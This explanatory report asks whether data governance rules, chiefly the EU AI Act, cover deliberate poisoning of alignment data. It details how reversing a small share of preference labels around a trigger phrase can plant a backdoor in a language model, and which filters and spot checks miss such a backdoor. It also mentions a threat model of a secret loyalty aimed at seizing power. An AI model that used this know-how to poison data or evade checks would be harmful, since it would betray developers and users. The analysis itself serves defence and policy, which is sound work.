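# Do training data governance rules cover deliberate poisoning of alignment data?

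## How alignment data is made and who could poison it

Alignment data is the examples and judgements that AI companies use to shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a vast quantity of general text. The model learns from this data to answer questions, keep a certain tone and refuse some requests. Alignment datasets are much smaller than the general text, and outside companies often supply them. Someone who deliberately corrupts one can plant behaviour that ordinary quality checks miss. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have written many rules on how companies should collect, document and check training data, often with copyright, privacy or bias in mind. It is less clear whether those rules also cover sabotage of alignment data, and the answer depends largely on how the data is made and who handles it.

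### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which completes text but does not yet hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

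Those later stages are together called post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer (the company that trains and releases the model; EU law calls it the provider) collects fine-tuning data, prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate these answers piece by piece, which is how it learns to answer prompts at all. A few thousand pairs can change a model substantially, according to Lambert, though a set that small does not always help with harder skills. Some well-known sets now contain more than a million pairs.

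Preference data comes next. Each record holds a prompt, two answers, and a note of which answer a person or another model judged better. Developers use these records in two main ways. One is to train a reward model on the comparisons so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of answers the judges preferred. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model. It trains the main model directly on each pair, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

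Fine-tuning gives the model one answer to copy, while a preference comparison also gives it an answer to avoid. This is part of what makes preference training flexible, but it also means that a single reversed comparison trains the model toward the bad answer and away from the good one.

Many developers now add a stage in which a program checks answers, for instance to mathematics problems. This works when an answer is clearly right or wrong. Tone and refusals still depend mostly on someone's judgement, and therefore on alignment data.

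### Where the data comes from

Developers write some alignment data themselves and buy a lot of the rest from data suppliers, which are outside companies or contractors that collect, write or label training data. The people who write or judge the answers are called annotators. In Lambert's account of a purchase, the developer and supplier first agree on long, detailed instructions that cover many corner cases. The comparisons then arrive in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical contract, and one of the smaller contracts costs about $500,000. The developer uses the early weeks for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of those batches because of poor quality. Lambert also describes suppliers repeatedly delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. None of this is sabotage, but it suggests how much buyers take on trust and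 how normal it is for a batch to contain bad records.

According to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms to do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public datasets, private datasets from unnamed third parties, users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the output of its own and other companies' models, and data that OpenAI and its vendors create. The summary covers training as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell from it which of these sources were used in the alignment stages.

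Models now generate much of the alignment data that people used to produce. Lambert writes that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing in fine-tuning data, because most people cannot write better answers at scale. For preference data, academic work finds that comparisons made by models perform about as well as human ones, and the widely used public dataset UltraFeedback consists of them. But the leading developers still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, so an annotator would probably have more influence over a leading model by judging answers than by writing them.

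### Poisoning, backdoors and the example batch

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) separates non-targeted attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance, from targeted attacks, which produce outputs the attacker has chosen. Testing tends to reveal general degradation but can miss targeted attacks, especially backdoors. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction. The model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger phrase and otherwise behaves normally.

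The trigger can be an ordinary remark. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." To poison preference data, they chose some of the records, put the trigger in the prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

An example batch built with the same method can serve as a test case for any rule. A supplier delivers 100,000 preference comparisons to a developer. Annotators have reversed 500 of them so that the model will obey harmful requests when a certain phrase appears. Each of the 500 has a prompt containing the phrase and a harmful request, followed by a refusal and a compliant answer, with the compliant answer marked as better.

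Reversing half a percent of the comparisons barely changes the overall error rate, but it can change which answers a reward model favours for prompts containing one phrase. Suppose that honest annotators pick the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. The batch then holds about 9,950 honest errors, and the 500 reversals raise the overall error rate from 10 per cent to 10.45. The honest errors do fairly little harm, because they are spread across every kind of prompt and correct judgements outnumber them nine to one. They narrow the gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers without reversing the ranking. The 500 reversals all involve the same phrase. If that phrase appears nowhere else in the batch, every comparison containing it favours the harmful answer, and the model has no contrary examples to learn from for those prompts.

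A spot check would probably miss this kind of poisoning. A reviewer who rechecks 1,000 comparisons at random should expect about 100 honest errors and five planted ones. If several annotators judge each comparison, the honest annotators can outvote a lone saboteur. But voting doesn't protect against a group that has agreed on its answers, or against someone who edits the file afterwards.

Honest annotators' errors do not cancel out as neatly as the random errors this arithmetic assumes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes adversarial attacks from noise that arises because tasks are hard, experts are scarce and annotators differ in systematic ways. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent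 annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A skew in the data therefore does not prove that someone attacked it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists conflicts between harmlessness and helpfulness among the common sources of error in preference data. This helps an attacker, because a deliberately reversed comparison on a dangerous request can look like one of these errors, made by an annotator who valued the helpful answer more.

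### Five possible attackers

In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) sort those who control AI data into creators, hosts, aggregators and users, and consider bad actors inside and outside these organisations. A preference comparison can pass through all four roles before training starts, and someone could change it at each point.

An outsider who breaks into a supplier and gains write access to the stored comparisons can choose exactly which ones to reverse, without inside help and after the annotators and reviewers have finished. Ordinary information security is most useful against this attacker because the attack starts with a break-in.

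An annotator with legitimate access can poison alignment data without breaking into anything, because they already have a login, an assignment and permission to record judgements. Only their intent is wrong. Annotators can label only the tasks they are given, so planting 500 reversals on a single phrase would probably take several people acting together, or someone whose job includes writing the prompts. Such jobs exist, and Lambert names prompt writing as one of the main uses of human work in post-training today.

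The supplier could do much more. It hires the annotators, runs the first quality checks and assembles the files, so its managers could plant records and then approve them. They might do this for money or under pressure from a government, and a supplier with several customers could poison the data it sends to all of them.

An employee of the developer works at the end of the chain, after incoming data has been checked. Banerjee, writing in the newsletter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's compute policy team, points out that an adversary with access to training datasets can insert poisoned examples that leave no obvious traces in the final model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers an attacker who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty so that it later helps the attacker seize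 power.

Users who manipulate feedback have the easiest access to alignment data but the least control over it. If a developer trains on conversations or ratings, a coordinated group with ordinary accounts can submit many that favor the same behavior. The group cannot see which ones the developer keeps, and filtering may remove most of them.

Several of these attackers may also be at work at once, without knowing of each other. Sanderson and colleagues study separate attackers on fine-tuning data and preference data, reasoning that each stage draws on different sources, often third parties whose data the developer cannot always verify.

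### What is known of real cases

Open campaigns to poison AI training data exist, and they target text that companies scrape from the web. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty material that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to damage it. An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that project members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some people who openly want to harm models may have the access that the fourth kind of attack requires. However, the claim rests on one source, and nothing connects it to alignment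 data.

A Reddit community about data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that campaigners of this sort got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary may just repeat live web pages, so this is poor evidence that anything false entered a model's training.

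State-adjacent propaganda has at least reached a source that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held roughly 40,000 English-language items from the pro-Russian Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 articles a year earlier. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra but filters what it takes, and 40,000 items are a tiny fraction of the archive's billions of pages.

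No confirmed case of deliberate poisoning of alignment data appears to be public as of early December 2026. The nearest case involves ordinary rule-breaking: *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for handing their training work to an AI. The developer got a model's output where it expected a person's, but cutting corners is not poisoning, which requires an aim to change how the model behaves. The case does show that annotators with legitimate access sometimes depart from their instructions.

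Security researchers still take the threat seriously. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned post-training datasets as a supply-chain attack that can end with a coding agent running malicious commands. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. As Microsoft notes, a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a successful attack might never be discovered. A company that did discover one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet unless a rule required it to report the attack.

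### Five questions for every rule

A rule could fail to deal with the example batch at several points, and five questions find them.

1. Does the rule reach alignment data? A duty that concerns only scraped text leaves the 100,000 comparisons untouched.
2. Does it cover deliberate manipulation, including by authorised people? The annotators who reversed the 500 had every right to open the files, so a ban on unauthorised access would not catch them.
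3. Does it bind the supplier? If only the developer has duties, the company best placed to notice the reversals owes nothing beyond its contract.
4. Must whoever discovers the poisoning report it before harm occurs? A developer that finds the 500 in time could quietly delete them, while the same annotators go on working for its competitors.
5. Does anyone independent check? The supplier wants its invoice paid and the developer wants its model released, so neither has much reason to go looking for a problem that the usual tests do not show.

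## How much poisoned data changes a model

In published experiments, researchers have planted a backdoor in a language model by reversing as little as half a per cent of its preference data. The example batch contains the same share, 500 in 100,000. But the researchers used a trained copy of the model to choose which comparisons to reverse, and nobody was checking the data. When they chose comparisons at random, they had to reverse 4 to 5 per cent. To make a model generally harmful without a trigger, they had to reverse about a quarter, and a buyer who measures error rates would notice that many reversals.

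### Early work on reward models

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 public comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger to some of the prompts, reversed the labels on those comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

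With 212 reversals, or half a per cent of the data, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher only 42.5 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 73 per cent for an unpoisoned model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned model was right 74.5 per cent of the time. This figure barely changed even when a tenth of the data was poisoned, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary comparisons would have seen nothing wrong.

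The finished model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and the backdoor emerged only when they poisoned about 5 per cent of the data, which took more than 2,000 reversals. Three per cent was enough if they ran PPO over the data twice, or if they poisoned only prompts on one harmful topic, though that narrower backdoor hardly worked on other topics. The finished model is harder to corrupt partly because it writes its own answers during PPO. The attacker cannot label those answers and has to rely on the reward model to score them wrongly. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that a method built to cope with annotators who often disagree is fairly robust to bad labels in general.

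RankPoison, an attack that Wang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, reverses labels so that the model writes longer answers, which cost more to produce, while its other behaviour stays much the same. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, later tested the attack on three models trained with DPO. Reversing 5 per cent of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons lengthened answers by an average of 55 per cent in Phi-3.5-mini, 108 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 163 per cent in Llama 2 13B. The attack used no trigger, so length seems much easier to shift than a model's refusals.

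The broadest survey of models, *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, first posted in October 2024), tested 22 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. One set of tests altered 3 per cent of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a brand or a political subject whenever a trigger appeared. Averaged over four such subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5 9B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family they were mostly more vulnerable than the smaller ones, while in the Yi-1.5 family they were less vulnerable. Another set of tests reversed the preferences in 5 per cent of a dataset to damage a particular quality. Helpfulness fell sharply in every model, but honesty fell much less.

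Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01 to 5 per cent and found a log-linear relation, meaning that the logarithm of the rate of mentions rises in a straight line with the share. For Llama 3 8B and the word "Tesla", each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate by about four (assuming natural logarithms). On the fitted line, mentions appear in 0.06 per cent of answers with no poisoned data, 0.12 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the data is poisoned, and 4.5 per cent when 3 per cent is poisoned. These figures suggest a milder effect than the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, because mentions are still very rare after the first doubling. The line also does not hold at higher shares, since for "Trump" in the same model it passes 100 per cent of answers when only 2.7 per cent of the data is poisoned.

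### What one reversed label does in DPO

In DPO a reversed label acts on the main model directly. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad\text{where}\qquad m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

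- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer marked as better, and $y_l$ the answer marked as worse.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. A lower value lets the model move further from the reference.
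- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons.

The quantity $m$ is the comparison's margin. It is positive when training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The loss on a single comparison is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Reversing the label swaps the two answers, which turns $m$ into $-m$ and the loss into $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The two are related very simply, because

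$$\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = \frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}} = e^{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m.$$

Reversing the label on a comparison therefore changes the loss on it by exactly the margin. If the margin is 2, the loss goes from about 0.13 to about 2.13. A model that has learned a comparison well has a large margin on it, so reversing the label increases the loss by a large amount.

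At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and a reversal doesn't change the loss. It still changes what the model learns, because it changes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters against the gradient. The reversed loss equals the original loss plus $m$, so the reversed gradient equals the original gradient plus the gradient of $m$. In a large neural network, that extra term changes as the parameters change, so nobody can add up the effect of 500 reversals in advance.

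In a log-linear model, each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights on them. (This is unrelated to the log-linear curve that Fu and colleagues fitted.) The gradient of $m$ is then $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, and it stays the same throughout training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this result and uses it to turn the attack into a search for a small set of comparisons whose fixed contributions add up to the push the attacker wants. The sum gives the push exactly, but the final model also depends on how strongly the honest data counteracts it. The number of reversals an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to that resistance.

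The experiments in that work are tiny. In one, reversing seven of 50 comparisons moved the retrained model a distance of 0.224 from the clean one and left it within about 0.012 of the attacker's target. The result confirms the mathematics, but the attack changed 14 per cent of the data, and the model was a simple log-linear one.

A dataset usually holds far more comparisons than the model has features. Because the effects of reversals add up, different sets of reversals can therefore produce the same total push, and some of those sets are smaller. Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of reversals in RankPoison. Starting with 5 per cent of comparisons reversed, they cut the number of reversals by 20 to 30 per cent on the set of 160,800 comparisons and by 8 to 13 per cent on a set of about 74,000, but could not reduce it on a set of 3,820. The largest cut lowers the share of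 comparisons reversed from 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. The reduction often weakened the attack too. For example, the answers of Phi-3.5-mini grew by 27 per cent instead of 55 per cent. The method also requires the attacker to see the whole labelled dataset, which a single annotator normally cannot.

### The half-per-cent result

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure for DPO. It found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data is enough to plant a backdoor, compared with at least 4 per cent for PPO. Rando and Tramèr put the PPO figure at about 5 per cent. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on the same public comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5 per cent is again about 212 pairs.

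The preprint *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) shows that the effect of poisoning can depend heavily on which comparisons are reversed. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 2.26 when half a per cent of the comparisons were reversed at random, and 3.42 when the same share was selected using a model already trained on the clean data. A random attack needed 4 per cent to reach the same level. After only two passes, the scores were nearly the same, at 2.09 with selected comparisons and 1.99 with random ones. On Mistral, by a different measure, half a per cent had a much weaker effect than one per cent.

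DPO is not obviously weaker than PPO against an attacker who reverses labels without selecting which ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both became vulnerable when around 4 to 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. DPO is weaker when the attacker can choose which examples to poison. They suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes it harder to select examples efficiently, since a similar approach had not helped Rando and Tramèr.

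Using a trigger matters even more than selecting which comparisons to reverse. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse a carefully selected 25 per cent of the comparisons to match the effect of reversing a random half. They call this impractical in the real world.

Training on the example batch might well corrupt a developer's reward model, judging by Rando and Tramèr's 212 reversals. It is much less certain that the finished model would obey harmful requests. The annotators chose their comparisons by the phrase in the prompt and had no access to the developer's model, so their attack is closer to the random attacks, which had little effect in DPO at a poisoning rate of half a per cent. However, each of their 500 pairs contrasts a clear refusal with clear compliance, while pairs in the public dataset are often much less distinct.

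Users who give feedback have even less control. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which users with nothing more than an account plant false knowledge through their ratings. Its DPO test used 2,000 preference pairs, 10 per cent of them poisoned. The model chose the planted answer to multiple-choice questions 11 per cent more than before, and the planted content appeared in 5 per cent of its free answers. These effects are small for such a large share of poisoned data. A short test of general knowledge showed no significant change.

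### Poison in two stages

All of these attacks target preference data. Sanderson and colleagues studied attackers who can also poison the fine-tuning data, and their results suggest that figures for attacks on a single stage understate the risk. They used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. The fine-tuning data held 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Their percentages for the fine-tuning stage are shares of those 4,500 examples.

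Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, just 90 examples, made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Then they gave it clean preference training, and compliance fell to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model at that point might conclude that the backdoor had gone. When the preference data was poisoned as well, it came back. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO:

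| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs reversed | Harmful requests with trigger obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The last row is closest to the example batch. Reversing a random half a per cent of the comparisons produced a backdoor that worked more than half the time, provided someone had also planted 90 bad fine-tuning examples. The attacker did not need a copy of the model to choose which comparisons to reverse.

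Under PPO, neither poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals nor reversing 5 per cent of the comparisons used for the reward model worked alone, but together they largely succeeded on the larger models. This appears to conflict with the work of Rando and Tramèr, who included poisoned data in fine-tuning in their main experiments but say that the attack also works when that stage is clean. The two papers used different models and training set-ups, and neither establishes which difference explains the discrepancy.

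The strong combined effects all came from one attacker using the same trigger in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own attacker with a different trigger, the two attacks barely strengthened each other. In the DPO version, the trigger from the preference stage made Llama's answers much more harmful, while the one from fine-tuning had only a small effect. Coordinated poisoning of both stages is therefore a greater concern than two unrelated attacks on the same model. The most plausible sources of a coordinated attack are a supplier that sells both kinds of data to the same developer, or an intruder or employee with access to both.

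### Number or share

Reporting poisoned data as a share of the training data is convenient, but that share may not determine whether an attack works. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The best-known results in "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" concern pretraining, not alignment data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 of these documents worked reliably at every model size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents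 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. However, gibberish is easy to plant, so these results are little evidence of whether a similar number of documents could undo a model's refusals.

In separate tests closer to alignment data, the same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of clean examples and examples that taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers did not test reversed preferences.

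The evidence on preference data is mixed. Rando and Tramèr found that two PPO passes over data with 3 per cent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 per cent, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the total, but the second pass repeated the same examples, which is different from adding new ones. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) finds in theory that an attacker who adds pairs to a DPO dataset to change the model's overall behaviour needs a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the dataset. This result does not cover triggers.

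These findings may be compatible. An attack without a trigger has to outweigh all the opposing clean comparisons, so adding clean data makes it harder. A backdoor mostly has to outweigh clean comparisons that contain the trigger, and there may be none, however large the dataset grows. If that is right, a developer cannot make 500 poisoned comparisons harmless just by adding another 900,000 clean ones. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on preference data by holding the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while the dataset grows.

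### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who reads the right record can see poisoned comparisons and bad refusals, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case in which reading the data does not help. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences after filtering out everything except numbers in the expected format. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

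The effect extended to more worrying traits. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, the student sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations from the data. Neither human reviewers nor a model used as a classifier detected the trait in the data.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. This limits the danger from outsiders but gives little protection to a developer that generates fine-tuning data with its own earlier models. The experiments do not show how small a share of teacher-generated data would be enough, because the whole fine-tuning set came from the teacher. A provenance record that names the model behind each example could help in a way that reading the examples could not.

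### What filters caught and missed

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four ways of finding poisoned comparisons, most of them borrowed from image classification. They poisoned 5 per cent of the data, ten times the share in the example batch, which should have made the poisoned comparisons easier to find.

The first method looks for records that stand apart in the model's internal representations, but the poisoned records did not stand apart. The second groups records by their gradients, and the only groups made up mainly of poison held between one and five records each. Removing the 10 per cent of records with the highest loss, on the theory that planted records are hard to learn, missed most of the poison. Removing the 10 per cent with the lowest loss caught about 60 per cent of the reversals that had been selected for their influence, but it was ineffective against random reversals. A developer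 would also have discarded much unpoisoned data and could not have known which kind of attack it faced.

Changing the training method did not help much either. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama 2 7B. Their average measure of damage was 30.0 for DPO, 28.6 for rDPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, and 22.7 for IPO, the best result. In other tests, the models responded to triggers that resembled the planted ones but had never appeared in the data, so blocking a known trigger may not fully close the backdoor.

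The newest defence does better, though against much larger attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that reversing a preference label in a log-linear model changes the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the change is the same whichever answer is marked as better, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The method ranks all comparisons by the damage a reversal could do and removes those at the top or gives them less weight.

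Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons, of which 30 per cent were reversed, a share they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. When the attack hit the most influential comparisons, removal cut the poisoned model's divergence from a clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target, the best version improved on a comparable defence without removal by only 9.3 per cent. Across three datasets, the better-performing versions beat plain DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were reversed. At smaller shares, the loss of honest data and other distortions from the defence could outweigh the harm it prevented, so it may do more damage than the attack when only half a per cent of a batch is reversed. The defence's guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates the number of reversals.

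### Small models and well-informed attackers

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Leading developers train far larger models, in more stages, on data from many sources. None of the experiments reproduced this whole process. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial model, but the researchers fine-tuned it after OpenAI had finished training it.

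Additional training stages can suppress a backdoor or let it survive. In one experiment, Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama with fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. A clean DPO stage suppressed a backdoor from fine-tuning so thoroughly that poisoned reward data could not revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO when the reward data was also poisoned. They also point out that a stage in which a program checks the answers has no preference labels to reverse, though this does little to protect refusals.

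The attackers in these experiments also knew more than most real ones would. They had the whole dataset, knew which training method would follow, and often had the model itself. An annotator has none of this. A supplier has its own data and could use an open model to choose which comparisons to poison, but an open model is a poor substitute for the developer's own. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential half per cent of comparisons for different models, they found a 22 per cent overlap between Mistral and Gemma and almost none between Llama 2 and either of them. An employee of the developer, or an intruder with the same access, is best placed to carry out the half-per-cent attack.

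## EU data and security rules for high-risk AI systems

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, are directly relevant to the example batch. Article 10 sets quality requirements for training data, and Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including data poisoning. Both apply only to high-risk AI systems, and not before December 2027. Article 15 is also unclear about whether a developer must guard against people who had permission to handle the data, a group that would include four of the five kinds of attacker described earlier.

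### Which systems, and from when

According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. That list includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

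The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to White & Case, companies needed more time because many of the technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. The duty to report serious incidents also begins on these later dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

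A general chatbot usually doesn't qualify as high-risk by either route. The introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the Act, puts chatbots in a separate group of systems subject to transparency duties. A developer that trains an ordinary chatbot on the example batch therefore has no duties under Article 10 or Article 15.

Suppose instead that the developer is building a system to assess job applicants, a use that is on the list. Each comparison now shows two assessments of the same application. The annotators have reversed 500 of the comparisons so that the model will praise any applicant whose CV contains a certain phrase.

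### Data quality under Article 10

Article 10 almost certainly covers alignment data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and DPO uses preference comparisons to do this. A developer that uses the comparisons only to train a reward model, which never goes on the market, could argue that they are not training data for the finished system. This argument is weak because the reward model exists only to train that system.

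The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still contains the data quality requirements after the July amendment, which removed one paragraph and changed two others. Developers must have data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. These must cover where the data came from, how the developer collected it, and preparation steps such as annotation, labelling and cleaning.

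A developer could probably meet the requirement on origin by recording which supplier delivered the batch and when. The text does not expressly require a record of which annotator made which judgement, although an investigator would need one to find the rest of a saboteur's work. The developer must also formulate its assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. Here it assumes that every label is someone's honest opinion, which is false for 500 of them, but it can formulate that assumption without testing it.

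A developer examining the data for bias, as the rules require, would probably miss the reversals too. The duty covers biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A developer would typically check for these by comparing results for groups of people, such as men and women. But the attacker's phrase need not be more common in any group. If it is an unusual phrase that only a few people know to use, the reversals will not visibly change the results for either men or women. The further duty to prevent and mitigate bias applies only to biases that the examination has identified.

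Data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The 500 reversals raise the batch's error rate by less than half a percentage point. A developer that rechecked a random sample would need more than 20,000 comparisons to detect the difference reliably, even if it knew the honest error rate was exactly 10 per cent. (This allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the reversals.) A developer that would accept the batch with only its honest errors will probably also accept it with the planted ones.

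Article 10 also lets developers meet the quality requirements across a combination of datasets instead of in each one. That makes sense for gaps and honest mistakes, which other data can make up for, but the fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that adding clean data does little to weaken a backdoor.

Commentary on Article 10 treats it mainly as a rule about data quality and bias. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to the article, *Data and data governance guideline*. According to the summary in Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, the guide aims to ensure adequate and representative data that avoids discriminatory results. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which maps the Act's requirements to particular risks, lists erroneous data under Article 10 and data poisoning under Article 15.

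But a reversed label is wrong whether someone reversed it by mistake or on purpose, and Article 10 has no exception for deliberate errors. A regulator could treat the 500 reversals as errors without having to prove intent. Article 15 names poisoning, but that doesn't prevent a regulator from applying Article 10, because the same failure can breach both.

This counter-reading seems right, but it may not help a regulator much. The developer only has to keep errors out "to the best extent possible", so it would reply that it ran the usual checks and that no known filter would reliably have found the reversals. The experiments on filtering would support that reply. The duty would work better against a developer that ran no checks, or that overlooked an obvious pattern, such as hundreds of prompts with the same odd phrase and every label favouring the applicant.

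### Who is an unauthorised third party?

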